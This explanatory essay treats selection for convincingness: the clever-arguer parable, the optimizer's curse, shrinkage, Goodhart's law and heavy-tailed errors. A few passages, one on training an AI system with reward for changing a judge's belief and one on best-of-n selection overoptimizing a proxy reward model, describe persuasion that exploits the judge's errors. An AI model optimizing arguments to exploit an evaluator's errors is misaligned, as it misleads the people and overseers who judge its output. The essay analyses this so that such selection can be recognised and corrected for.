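# How searching for arguments for a fixed conclusion produces convincing falsehoods

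## What it means to search for arguments for a fixed conclusion

A fixed conclusion is a claim that someone settles on before looking for arguments to support it. Defence lawyers, advertisers and competitive debaters work this way, as does anyone who has already decided to buy a car and is now listing its merits. People usually criticize such reasoning as dishonest, but it also has a statistical problem that affects honest people. Someone who tries many arguments for a claim and keeps the most convincing one is selecting for anything that makes an argument convincing, including mistakes in the audience's judgment, so the argument they keep may be convincing but false.

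The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) called reasoning toward a fixed conclusion "sham reasoning". In the passage reprinted as the Lyceum Institute's *C.S. Peirce on “Sham Reasoning”* (2024), he described people who claim to govern their conduct by reason but check where a method of reasoning will lead before they accept it, so that "it is the conclusion which determines what the reasoning shall be". Peirce thought morality might need some of this caution but science should have none, because an experimenter has to agree to accept a result before knowing what it is. A century later, the philosopher Susan Haack (1995) used his distinction to criticize "advocacy research", which she thought had become so common that people were losing the concept of honest inquiry.

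### The clever arguer and the curious inquirer

Most later writers on AI and rationality who discuss this kind of search start from a parable in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Bottom Line* (2007). Two sealed boxes, A and B, are up for auction, and one contains a diamond. Outward signs give weak evidence of which one it is. For example, boxes with diamonds are more likely than empty ones to bear a blue stamp. A clever arguer offers to work for whichever owner bids more, and the owner of box B wins. The arguer writes the conclusion, that box B contains the diamond, at the bottom of a sheet of paper, then fills in the lines above with every sign that favours B and leaves out the signs that favour A.

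A curious inquirer starts with the same blank sheet. She lists the signs on both boxes, weighs them, and only then writes, as her last line, that box B has an 85% chance of holding the diamond.

The two sheets might look much alike, but only the inquirer's depends on where the diamond is. If the diamond were in the other box, the signs would probably be different, and the inquirer's figure would change with them. The arguer's last line would stay the same because it depends only on who paid. Had the owner of box A bid more, the same arguer would have looked at the same blue stamp and written "box A". A reader who sees only that last line therefore learns which owner bid more, but nothing about the diamond. The arguer can't fix this by adding better lines above, because the last line was already right or wrong when it was written.

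The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. *Likelihood ratio*, a wiki entry by So8res on the AI Alignment Forum, uses a murder as an example. If Professor Plum killed Mr. Boddy, there is a 25% chance that he used a knife; if Mrs. White did it, the chance is 5%. A knife wound therefore has a likelihood ratio of 25/5 = 5 in favour of Plum. A detective who began by thinking the two equally likely, with no other suspects, should now give odds of five to one that Plum did it, a probability of about 83%.

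An observation supports a claim when the likelihood ratio is above 1. *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* (Vieland, 2016) credits the philosopher Ian Hacking with stating this rule in 1965 as the law of likelihood. At a ratio of exactly 1, the observation is no evidence either way. The arguer's last line has a ratio of 1 because he writes "box B" with the same probability wherever the diamond is. If the inquirer's estimates are generally accurate and the boxes were equally likely to hold the diamond at the start, her 85% corresponds to a ratio of 85/15, a little under 6.

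Applying the parable to other cases requires a few more terms. A *search* is any process that tries many arguments and keeps the ones that do best, and the *search size* is the number of arguments it tries. The *judge* is whoever or whatever decides how convincing an argument is, which may be a reader, a voter, a computer model that rates texts, or the searcher. *Convincingness* is how far an argument moves a given judge towards its conclusion. It depends on both the argument and the judge, since a chart that persuades an investor may not persuade a statistician.

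Some of that movement is deserved. A blue stamp ought to raise anyone's estimate for box B. The remainder is *judgment error*, the part of convincingness that does not come from the argument's real merit:

convincingness = merit + judgment error

How far an argument moves a judge equals its merit plus an error. Merit is how far the argument would move someone who weighed it correctly. The error can be negative, as when a sound but tedious argument fails to move anyone. The equation is awkward to use in practice because the judge experiences only the total.

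### Weak evidence, not zero

The parable goes too far if taken literally. It would require jurors to ignore every prosecutor, since prosecutors also know their conclusion before they begin arguing.

The blogger dkl9 (2023), in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, replied that the parable leaves out how hard the arguer's job is. For many false claims, an advocate with ordinary resources cannot put together a convincing case. The hearer therefore learns nothing about the diamond from the fact that an arguer tried to argue for box B, but does learn something from the fact that the arguer succeeded. Suppose, with invented figures, that a skilled advocate can make a convincing case for 90% of true claims and 60% of false ones. Then a convincing case has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and a hearer who started at 50% should move to 60%.

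An advocate's failure to argue well is also evidence, for the same reason. A post at Econlib, an economics site, argues that mediocre arguments from a very able advocate should make the hearer less confident in the claim, because if such a person can't find better arguments, there may be none. Yudkowsky had accepted a similar point years earlier, in the discussion beneath *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), his sequel to the parable. He wrote that a hearer's estimate should start at one half, rise with each sign the arguer names, and drop sharply at the word "therefore", when the hearer learns that no more signs are coming. A commenter, "g", added that a run of poor points at the start already counts against the claim, since people usually lead with their best material. The same commenter imagined lightning killing the arguer just after he announces which box he favours. The estimate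 should then stay at about one half, because the hearer knows only the conclusion.

All of this assumes a hearer who can tell a strong case from a weak one. Slate Star Codex's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, a blog essay reposted in 2019, describes what happens without that ability. As a young man, its author read *Ages in Chaos*, Immanuel Velikovsky's rewriting of ancient history, and found it obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals obviously correct, then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, and so on for several more rounds. He stopped changing his mind after reading other cranks, whose theories were just as persuasive but could not all be true. One traced the story of Noah's Flood to the sinking of Atlantis, another to a shift in the Earth's orbit. He decided that his own sense of being convinced was worthless in this field and that he would side with the professors. In the terms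 above, he could find convincing arguments for false theories as easily as for true ones, so the ratio had fallen to 1.

The parable and the reply disagree about how often a false claim acquires a convincing argument. dkl9 remarks that if this happens easily, "you're convinced by the wrong things". That is fair, but it also depends on the arguer's resources, not only on the hearer's standards. The reply assumes an arguer with ordinary resources. Someone who can try ten thousand versions of a case on the same fallible judge has more than that, and the longer such a search runs, the closer the ratio can come to 1.

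### Lying, selective reporting and selection for convincingness

People who complain about a misleading case often confuse several things the advocate might have done, the plainest of which is lying. *Artful Paltering*, a set of studies of deception in negotiation by Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, defines lying by commission as the active use of false statements. It distinguishes this from passively omitting relevant information and from "paltering", which is actively using true statements to create a false impression. Yudkowsky's arguer does not lie by commission, because the blue stamp is really there.

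The arguer reports only the favourable facts. *A Rational Argument*, another Yudkowsky essay on Read the Sequences, gives the example of a campaign manager whose candidate for mayor has filled in a newspaper's sixteen-item questionnaire. The candidate compares well with his rivals on every item except question 11, which asks whether he has ever been a supervillain. The manager can publish the questionnaire without question 11, and every answer in it will be true. Voters who take the fifteen answers at face value will go wrong, because they also need to ask why they are seeing those fifteen.

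Davis (2019), in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, gives the example of a coin that lands either heads two times in three or tails two times in three, with both kinds equally likely beforehand. Each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and each tail halves them. Someone flips the coin ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. If the reporter picked those three flips in advance, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads, a probability of 0.89. If the reporter mentions every head and no tails, the other seven flips must have been tails, so the odds are 1 to 16 and the probability is 0.06. A hearer who knows the reporter's rule gets the right probability in either case, but one who assumes the first rule when the reporter followed the second will believe 0.89 instead of 0.06.

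People tend to make too little allowance for what they have not heard, even when someone tells them it is missing. In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) had students read about six legal cases and guess how many of twenty jurors, all of whom had read both sides, favoured the plaintiff. Students who read only the plaintiff's arguments guessed 12.3 on average, and those who read only the defendant's guessed 9.5. Both groups had read repeatedly in the instructions that their information was partial, yet they were more confident than students who had read both sides. In a later experiment, the gap between the two one-sided groups was 2.7 jurors instead of 7.1 when students first rated how strong the other side's case was likely to be.

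The arguments contained no facts beyond a background summary that every student had read. Hidden facts therefore cannot explain why the arguments swayed the students, who were responding to how one side presented the case.

Selection for convincingness, the subject of this report, can happen even when a persuader tells no lies and discloses every fact. The persuader can still choose among the arguments that connect those facts to the conclusion, and keep the one that convinces the judge. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) gives an example. An investor is considering an entrepreneur's sixth start-up, and everybody knows that the first two failed and the next three succeeded. In truth, every start-up has the same unknown chance of success, and the investor begins by treating all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The right forecast is then (successes + 1)/(attempts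 + 2), which is 4/7, or 57%.

The entrepreneur wants a higher forecast and suggests that things changed after the second failure, so that only the last three start-ups count. The forecast becomes 4/5, or 80%. The investor compares the two stories by how probable each makes the record she sees. That probability is 1.7% under the true story and 8.3% under the entrepreneur's. She adopts the false story because it fits the record five times better.

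The entrepreneur could have placed the change anywhere. Repeating the calculation for each possible place shows the whole set of candidates:

| Story about the record | Forecast for the sixth start-up | Probability of the record |
|---|---|---|
| No change (true) | 57% | 1.7% |
| Change after the first | 67% | 2.5% |
| Change after the second | 80% | 8.3% |
| Change after the third | 75% | 2.8% |
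| Change after the fourth | 67% | 1.7% |

Every false story predicts a better outcome than the true one and fits the record at least as well. Searching through just five stories is enough to make a mildly promising investment look excellent. The investor mistakenly gives the story full credit for its fit, without allowing for the entrepreneur having chosen it after seeing the results.

This is a theoretical model, and its investor does not think up stories of her own. Schwartzstein and Sunderam report, however, that their main results hold qualitatively when the audience is more sceptical of persuaders with something to gain.

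The remedies for lies and omissions do little for her. A fact-checker would find nothing to correct, and fuller disclosure can make matters worse, because a longer record gives the entrepreneur more points at which to claim that things changed. Courts deal with omissions by giving each side an advocate, and in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* Yudkowsky judged two opposed arguers almost as good as one curious inquirer when only two answers are possible. But in Schwartzstein and Sunderam's model, competing persuaders push one another towards stories that fit the past too well, and the audience learns little from the data. No one has to intend to deceive her, since an entrepreneur who sincerely tries out several readings of his own history and keeps the one that sounds best will arrive at the same pitch.

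Such searches occur in very different settings. A developer can train an AI system with reward for changing a judge's belief, which strengthens whatever arguments moved the judge. A political or commercial campaign can write dozens of messages, test them on samples of voters or customers, and run the ones that score best. Across a culture, the search needs no organiser, because people retell the theories that catch their attention and drop the others. A person who wants a particular conclusion can also privately consider reasons until one feels good enough, which is rationalization, a search in which the searcher and the judge are the same person.

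## Why the most convincing of many arguments is overrated

The entrepreneur in Schwartzstein and Sunderam's example needed only five stories to find one that misled the investor. The reason that searching works so well takes four steps:

1. Convincingness is merit plus judgment error.
2. A search that keeps the most convincing argument selects for that total, so it favours large errors as well as large merit.
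3. A fixed conclusion is equally true, or equally false, whichever argument wins. The search therefore cannot select for its truth.
4. If the conclusion is false, a longer search finds larger errors in its favour and brings the judge no closer to the truth.

The first step is true by definition, but it matters only if the error varies from one argument to the next. A juror who trusts a lawyer completely may overrate all her arguments by the same amount, and then the lawyer gains nothing from trying fifty of them. But a juror who is too easily swayed by vivid anecdotes will overrate the arguments that contain them more than the rest.

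Someone with an independent way to test arguments could discard the unsound ones before choosing the most convincing. Most searchers have only the judge's reaction, which doesn't distinguish sound arguments from unsound ones that seem convincing.

The last two steps need more care, and the statistics of choosing among uncertain options help with both.

### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) considers people who estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. It assumes that the estimates are unbiased, meaning that each option's errors would average zero if the analyst repeated the work many times. Even so, the chosen option is on average worth less than its estimate. An option is more likely to have the highest estimate if its error is positive, so positive errors are more common among chosen options than among all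 options.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reprints Smith and Winkler's simplest example. Three options are each worth zero, but their values have to be estimated. The errors in the estimates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one, so about two thirds of them lie between −1 and +1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who takes it at face value will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. This expected disappointment is 0.56 with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten.

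Ben-Haim also gives a short proof that the average disappointment can't be negative, whatever the options are worth. The proof compares the chosen option with the one that is truly best. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high, because it was chosen for having the highest estimate, and its true value is at most as high. Its error, the estimate minus the true value, is therefore at least as large as the best option's. The best option is the same one however the estimates fall, so its error averages zero, and the chosen option's error must average zero or more.

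Options usually differ in value, and this weakens the curse because a clearly superior option tends to win on its merits. Smith and Winkler also simulated three options worth −Δ, 0 and +Δ, with the same errors as before. Their published figures for disappointment were too low because of a mistake in the simulation, and anyone who consults the original paper will find 0.22 for a gap of one standard deviation. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse*, replaced that figure with 0.54:

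| Gap between neighbouring options (Δ) | Expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The curse is also weaker when errors are correlated. Suppose two options have the same value, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the chooser will pick it. If the errors always match, the chosen estimate is too high only half the time, so it is right on average. A thousand rewordings of one argument share most of their errors, so they amount to a much smaller search than a thousand separate ideas.

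### A thousand worthless arguments

Suppose a conclusion is false, every argument for it has zero merit, and the judge's errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of one. The convincingness of the most convincing argument is then just the largest error, which averages 1.54 for ten arguments, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, by the essayist Gwern, collects ways to compute these averages.

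Now suppose the judge is strict and accepts the conclusion only if an argument scores above 3. About one in 740 worthless arguments scores that high, so the judge rejects each one with probability 0.99865. The probability of rejecting all of a thousand such arguments is 0.99865^1000, or 0.26, so at least one gets through 74% of the time.

| Search size | Average score of the best argument | Chance that at least one scores above 3 |
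|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.13% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.3% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 74% |

The judge is equally careful in every row of this table. The same standard works well against someone who has only one argument but fails against someone who can pick the most convincing of a thousand, and she may not know which of them she is facing.

A judge can make the search longer by raising her standard. At 3 standard deviations, an arguer needs about 510 attempts for an even chance of success, and at 4 about 22,000. That would stop most human advocates, though perhaps not one who can generate and test arguments automatically. But the returns to searching diminish quickly if the judge's errors are normally distributed. The largest error among n arguments averages no more than √(2 ln n) standard deviations, where ln is the natural logarithm, and Gwern calculates an average of only 6.45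 for ten billion draws. Very large errors are much easier to find if the distribution has heavier tails than a normal curve.

The winning score also depends on the judge. If the arguer takes the best of the thousand arguments to a second judge whose errors are unrelated to the first's, its average score falls from 3.24 to zero. The LessWrong post *argument overfitting* suggests, as an extreme case, that the argument a person would find most persuasive might persuade nobody else. Real judges share many of their errors, so a successful argument usually remains somewhat persuasive to a new audience. A second judge provides little protection if they share the weakness that the first search exploited.

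### Shrinkage

Smith and Winkler recommend treating a high estimate with "disciplined skepticism". Shrinkage pulls each estimate towards the average of its group, and pulls noisier estimates further. If the errors are normally distributed, Bayes' rule gives the right amount of shrinkage.

Let *m* be the average true value of the options, *s* the standard deviation of their true values and *t* the standard deviation of the errors. An option with true value *v* receives the estimate *x* = *v* + error. Before seeing the estimate, the chooser expects *v* to lie near *m*, and the estimate suggests that it lies near *x*. If the true values are also normal, Bayes' rule makes the probability density of *v*, given *x*, proportional to the product of two bell curves:

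exp(−(*v* − *m*)²/2*s*²) × exp(−(*x* − *v*)²/2*t*²)

The product is another bell curve, so its average lies at its peak. At the peak the slope of the exponent is zero, which means that (*v* − *m*)/*s*² = (*x* − *v*)/*t*². Solving for *v* gives

corrected estimate = *m* + *w*(*x* − *m*), where *w* = *s*²/(*s*² + *t*²)

The weight *w* is the share of the variation in estimates that comes from real differences between options. It is 1 when the estimates contain no error, and it falls towards 0 as errors grow.

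The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), tested this correction on simulated charities. Their true effects averaged zero with a standard deviation of 100 lives, and the evaluator's errors had a standard deviation of 50. The correction multiplies each estimate by 10,000/(10,000 + 2,500) = 0.8, so an estimate of 250 lives shrinks to 200. Over ten thousand runs with 30 charities each, the uncorrected estimate for the top charity was typically about 50 lives too high. After shrinkage, overestimates and underestimates were equally common.

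The winner needs no further discount for having won, provided that *m*, *s* and *t* are right. The corrected figure is already what the option is worth on average, given its estimate. The chooser picks the winner by looking only at the estimates, so the fact that it won adds no information about its true value that the estimates don't already contain. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, another LessWrong post, quotes Smith and Winkler making this point, that the chooser knows the estimates but not the true values when she decides, and should reason from what she knows.

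Unequal errors cause a further problem, which another commenter on that post illustrated with boxes of gold coins. One box holds 50 coins and is labelled correctly. Nine other boxes hold 45 coins each, but someone has changed each label by adding the roll of one twenty-sided die and subtracting the roll of another. The nine labels read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. Anyone who picks the highest label takes the box marked 60 and gets 45 coins, five fewer than the correctly labelled box holds.

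In titotal's version, half the charities were speculative. Their estimates had errors with a standard deviation of 200, four times that of the rest, but their true effects were no better on average. A speculative charity had the highest estimate 93% of the time. Choosing between the top speculative charity and the top well-understood one by their raw estimates was right only about 30% of the time. Shrinkage, which gave the speculative estimates a weight of 0.2 and the others 0.8, raised this to about 75%.

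The same thing should happen with arguments. If a judge can check arithmetic but knows little about ancient history, she will make larger errors about historical arguments, and a search across both kinds will usually return a historical one. The searcher doesn't need to know her weaknesses, because the arguments that the judge assesses least accurately have the most extreme scores.

The formula also shows that a search finds some merit along with the error. Arguments for a false conclusion still differ in merit, since an empty box can have a blue stamp. If merit and error vary equally, *w* is one half, and half of the winner's lead over the average argument is merit. When the scores have a standard deviation of one, the best of a thousand arguments leads by 3.24, of which 1.62 is merit and 1.62 is error. The fourth step of the argument therefore understates how much a search can help a false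 conclusion. The search finds larger errors, but it also finds the facts that most strongly support the false conclusion, and these would mislead even a judge who weighed each argument correctly but didn't know about the search.

Shrinkage requires more information than the audience for an argument usually has. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse*, a survey of methods in genetics, describes a more general version called Tweedie's formula, which calculates the correction from the distribution of all the estimates. The formula requires normal errors but makes no assumption about how the true values vary. A company that tests several versions of a web page has all those estimates, and Mudd (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, reports using shrinkage on such tests at Meta. An audience that hears only the winning argument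 does not have estimates for the others.

### One conclusion instead of many options

The comparison between arguments and options fails at the third step, because the optimizer's curse usually concerns options that differ in true value. Searching among such options is worthwhile even though the result disappoints. In the example with a gap of one standard deviation, choosing blindly would find the best option 33% of the time, and following the estimates would find it 73% of the time. *The optimizer's curse*, a 2026 post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, stresses that the chooser makes good decisions but expects too much from them.

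*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates two problems for people who run experiments. One is overestimating the winner, and the other is regret, the amount by which the winner falls short of the truly best option. Having more options can make the chooser too optimistic about the winner and still lead her to a better option than she would otherwise have found.

Someone searching for arguments for a fixed conclusion has no such compensation. If box B is empty, it is empty whichever argument the clever arguer uses. No argument can make the conclusion any truer, so choosing between arguments neither gains nor loses any truth. This matches the case where all the options have equal value, which Smith and Winkler call in a sense the worst possible, since even perfect estimates could not tell the options apart.

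A judge can't use shrinkage to decide whether to believe the conclusion either. Shrinkage pulls an argument's score towards *m*, the average merit of arguments for that conclusion, so the judge needs to know *m*. But true conclusions tend to have better arguments than false ones, so a judge who is unsure whether the conclusion is true is also unsure of *m*. Assuming a value for *m* means already assuming something about whether the conclusion is true.

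An auction is a closer comparison in this respect. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) describes oil companies bidding for the right to drill on one piece of land. The oil is worth the same to all of them, but their experts' estimates differ, and the company with the most optimistic experts tends to win. It may then lose money, or at least earn less than it expected. Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, first described this winner's curse in 1971. Some writers now use the name for the optimizer's curse too, although that involves one chooser estimating the values of many options rather than many bidders estimating the value of one object.

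Thaler reports an experiment in which Bazerman and Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and other small objects, each worth $8, to business students at Boston University. The students' estimates averaged only $5.13, but the winning bid averaged $10.01 over 48 auctions. Similarly, an audience can be sceptical of arguments on average and still badly overrate one of them.

A careful bidder can avoid the winner's curse by asking what the object is probably worth if her bid is the highest. The more rivals she has, the more she should allow for having been too optimistic. Capen and his colleagues remarked that a company might feel fine about beating two or three others but ought to feel ill about beating fifty. Someone who hears an argument should make the same kind of allowance, but rarely knows how many other arguments it was chosen over, whereas bidders often have some idea how many rivals they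 face.

### What the judge knows about the search

The harm from this ignorance depends on how much better the arguments for true conclusions are than those for false ones. Suppose every argument for a true conclusion has a merit of 1, every argument for a false one has a merit of 0, and the errors are as before. A judge who hears one argument chosen at random, and accepts its conclusion only if it scores above 3, will accept 2.3% of true conclusions and 0.13% of false ones. Acceptance has a likelihood ratio of about 17, which would raise her probability that the conclusion is true from 50% to 94%.

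If the arguer has secretly chosen the best of a thousand arguments, the same judge accepts almost every true conclusion but also 74% of the false ones. The ratio of these two acceptance rates falls to 1.35, which justifies raising her confidence in a conclusion only from 50% to 57%. Her standard has lost nearly all its value, even though she applied it to the same kinds of argument.

A judge who knows about the thousand attempts can do far better by raising her standard to 4.7. She again accepts only 0.13% of false conclusions, but she now accepts about 10% of true ones, a ratio of nearly 80. The best of a thousand arguments is then stronger evidence than one random argument could be. The largest of a thousand normal errors is big, but its standard deviation is only about 0.35, compared with 1 for a single error, so she can predict its size fairly well and subtract most of it.

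Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, proved a general version of this result. When errors are normal, selecting the highest results from a larger sample always helps a decision maker who allows for the selection. But the paper's 2018 version shows that selection makes a single result less informative if the errors follow an exponential distribution, which has a thicker upper tail than the normal. The Gumbel distribution lies between these cases, and selecting the best of *k* attempts adds ln *k* to the error. A judge who knows *k* can subtract that amount and be exactly as well informed as if there had been no search.

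The third step of the argument therefore needs qualifying. Searching for arguments can't make a conclusion truer, but the best argument found may still be evidence of whether it is true, because a true conclusion has better candidate arguments overall. This supports dkl9's claim that an advocate's success is weak evidence. The judge is wrong to give that success as much weight as it would deserve if the advocate had tried only one argument.

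A judge may be able to infer something about the number of attempts from the persuader's incentives. In *Strategic Costly Sample Selection*, a work in progress, Lauermann and Wolinsky (2025) model a persuader who pays a small fixed cost for each attempt and shows only the best result. The judge never learns the number of attempts, but she knows what each one costs and takes into account how many the persuader would choose to make. She learns something from the result if the persuader doesn't know whether the claim is true. A persuader who does know has a reason to search harder when the claim is false, because a weak case needs more attempts to look like a strong one. Under some additional assumptions the judge can learn something even then, although the extra searching can make the result less informative.

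In these models, the judge understands the persuader's situation and corrects for it properly. *Persuasion Bias in Science* reports an experiment based on an earlier model by Di Tillio and his colleagues. One participant played a researcher who could manipulate the choice of sample, and another played an evaluator who decided whether to approve the research. The researchers behaved much as the theory predicted, but the evaluators departed from it significantly, and the researchers always benefited from being able to manipulate the sample.

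## When more searching makes the chosen argument worse

An overrated argument can still be the best one available. When merit and judgment error are both normally distributed, as in the shrinkage example, a longer search finds an argument that is more overrated but also better. With some other kinds of judgment error, trying more candidates eventually makes the chosen argument worse, even though it keeps getting more convincing.

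### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tracks a goal less well once people target the measure. The economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark about British monetary policy in 1975. For someone searching for arguments, convincingness is the measure and merit is the goal. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways the link between measure and goal can fail.

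The regressional form requires only noise, and the optimizer's curse is an example of it. An editor who prints the most convincing of fifty arguments for a land tax probably gets one that is worse than she thinks but better than most of the others. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this form unavoidable with any inexact measure.

The extremal form occurs when a rule of thumb that works in ordinary cases breaks down in extreme ones. Essays with more references tend to be more careful, so a reader may learn to trust them. But a writer who puts four hundred references in an essay was probably collecting them instead of reading them.

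People who understand a subject usually speak about it fluently, so fluency is a sign of merit. But a speaking coach can make an ignorant advocate fluent without teaching him the subject. This is the causal form, in which someone produces the sign without its usual cause.

The adversarial form involves a second person with different aims. A lobbyist who learns that a senator trusts small farmers can find a farmer to present the chemical industry's case.

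### Light and heavy tails

Even regressional errors can cancel all the benefit of searching if very large errors are common enough. In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Thomas and Kwa (2023) considered candidates whose score is merit plus an independent error. As the bar for selection rises, the change in the average merit of candidates scoring above it depends on the tails of the merit and error distributions, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare.

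Suppose first that merit and error are both normal, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, and that an argument scores 10. The probability density of a merit of 0 and an error of 10 is proportional to exp(−10²/2) = exp(−50). For a merit of 5 and an error of 5, it is proportional to exp(−5²/2 − 5²/2) = exp(−25), which is about 70 billion times higher. Because two fairly large values are far more common than one very large value, requiring a higher score raises both merit and error.

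Now suppose that the density of a large error *x* falls only as 1/*x*³. An error of 10 is then just eight times rarer than an error of 5, while a merit of 5 is still about 270,000 times rarer than a merit of 0. So an argument that scores 10 is almost certainly an ordinary argument with a huge error. An error of 101 is only about 3% rarer than an error of 100, so raising the required score at that level does almost nothing to select for merit.

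Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, state the conditions exactly. Let *V* be merit and *X* the error. The average merit of candidates scoring above *t* falls back to the average merit of all candidates, as *t* grows, if:

- *V* and *X* are independent, and *V* has a finite average;
- P(*X*₁ + *X*₂ > *t*)/P(*X* > *t*) approaches 2 for two independent errors, which means that when two errors add up to a huge total, one of them usually accounts for nearly all of it;
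- *t*^*p* × P(*V* > *t*)/P(*X* > *t*) approaches 0 for some *p* above 1, so that extreme merit is much rarer than extreme error.

Strong selection succeeds under a different condition on the error *X*. If P(*X* > *t* + 1)/P(*X* > *t*) approaches 0 as *t* grows, as it does for normal errors, the average merit of the candidates above the bar grows without limit as the bar rises. This again requires independence, and merit must also have a finite average but no maximum.

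Thomas and Kwa call the heavy-tailed outcome "catastrophic" because selection ends up no better than a random choice. Selection can't do worse than that on average while merit and error are independent, since more merit always helps a candidate score above the threshold.

*When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) reports the same pattern in a simulation of 50 firms. Each firm had a skill of 1 or 0, with equal probability, and its performance was its skill plus an amount of luck that stayed the same over time. In every period, new firms replaced the worst-performing tenth. When luck was normally distributed, the share of skilled firms kept rising. When luck came from a very heavy-tailed distribution, Student's *t* with one degree of freedom, the share rose at first and then fell back towards 50%.

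The same assumptions can describe a mixture of sound arguments, with a merit of 1, and unsound ones, with a merit of 0. The share of sound arguments among those scoring above a given bar is then easy to calculate:

| Bar | Sound, with normal errors | Sound, with heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 60% |
| 1 | 76% | 67% |
| 2 | 87% | 63% |
| 3 | 94% | 59% |
| 5 | 99% | 55% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 53% |

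With the heavy-tailed errors, a judge does best with a threshold of about 1. About one argument in thirty scores above 10, so a search easily finds one, but a score that high is almost no help in telling whether the argument is sound. This distribution is extreme, and with milder heavy tails a search would have to run longer before its results got worse.

The decline disappeared when Denrell and colleagues gave each firm new luck each period, because one huge stroke of luck no longer protected a firm permanently. The equivalent for arguments is to test each one on a series of judges whose errors are unrelated. Repeated tests on the same audience don't help, because the same error recurs each time.

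### Errors that depend on merit

Independence is a strong assumption, as Thomas and Kwa acknowledge. A reviewer commenting beneath their essay objects that an expert's opinion of a proposal normally tracks its quality, but extremely clever manipulation in a proposal would break this relationship completely. The reviewer did not expect this to behave like independent noise. Dependence can also help, since some very good proposals, such as formal proofs, are unusually easy to check.

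If the judge's errors depend on an argument's merit, the highest-scoring argument can be worse than a random choice, even if the errors have light tails and the judge has no bias. Suppose half the candidates are sound, with a merit of +1, and the judge scores them perfectly. The other half are unsound, with a merit of −1, and her errors about them are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3. She underrates unsound arguments as often as she overrates them, but the search discards the ones she underrates. Every sound argument scores exactly 1, so a single unsound argument beats them all if she overrates it by more than 2.

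| Search size | Chance that the winner is sound |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 62% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 2% |

A little searching helps here because two candidates are more likely than one to include a sound argument. Searching further mainly increases the chance that an unsound argument will happen to look the most convincing.

### Extreme scores as a sign of unreliability

Unequal errors misled the evaluator in titotal's simulation of speculative charities, and they can also make the highest scores a bad sign. Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu studied the equivalent problem for human performance in a 2012 paper, *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*. They modelled players whose success depended on both skill and luck, with luck mattering more for some than for others. Time's *Brilliant* reports that the most skilled players ended up in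 a second tier, below players who had got lucky early or taken big risks that paid off. A spectacular record was evidence that a player's results depended heavily on luck. Denrell and Liu therefore recommended learning from people with "high, but not exceptional, performance".

Some evidence suggests a similar pattern outside simulations. Oikofuge's blog post *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* discusses a later study that connects Denrell and Liu's theory to real incomes. According to its title, cognitive ability levels off among the highest earners.

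Suppose the merit of arguments is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The judge assesses half the arguments well, with errors that have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the other half badly, with a standard deviation of 3. She can't tell which half an argument belongs to. An argument that scores 2 has an expected merit of 0.78, but one that scores 4 has an expected merit of 0.43, because 99% of the arguments that score 4 come from the half she assesses badly. Expected merit doesn't return to 0.78 until the score is nearly 8.

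A hearer should therefore distrust an argument for being overwhelming only when that suggests she can't assess it reliably. To find out, she should ask which kinds of argument can affect her that strongly. If they are mostly kinds she is bad at assessing, she should be less impressed by this argument than by a merely good one. But if her errors are normally distributed with the same spread for every kind of argument, the most convincing argument is still her best choice.

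### The measured curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far searching helps before it starts to make results worse. It studied reward models, which are AI models trained on comparisons to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Because human judgments are expensive, the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller proxy models on its choices. In best-of-*n* selection, a language model writes *n* answers and the researchers keep the one that the proxy scores highest. They could then check that answer's gold score.

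As *n* grew, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score continued to rise. The gold score followed the formula

gold score = *d*(α − β*d*), where *d* = √(ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*)

The distance *d* measures how much the selection changes the distribution of answers. The constant α reflects the initial gain from searching, and β reflects how fast errors undo that gain. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for searches of up to 60,000.

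The gain peaks at *d* = α/2β, where the slope is zero, and falls to zero at twice that distance. The decline is gradual because *d* grows so slowly with *n*. If the best search size were 100, the gain under the formula would not reach zero until about five million answers, far more than any search in the experiment used.

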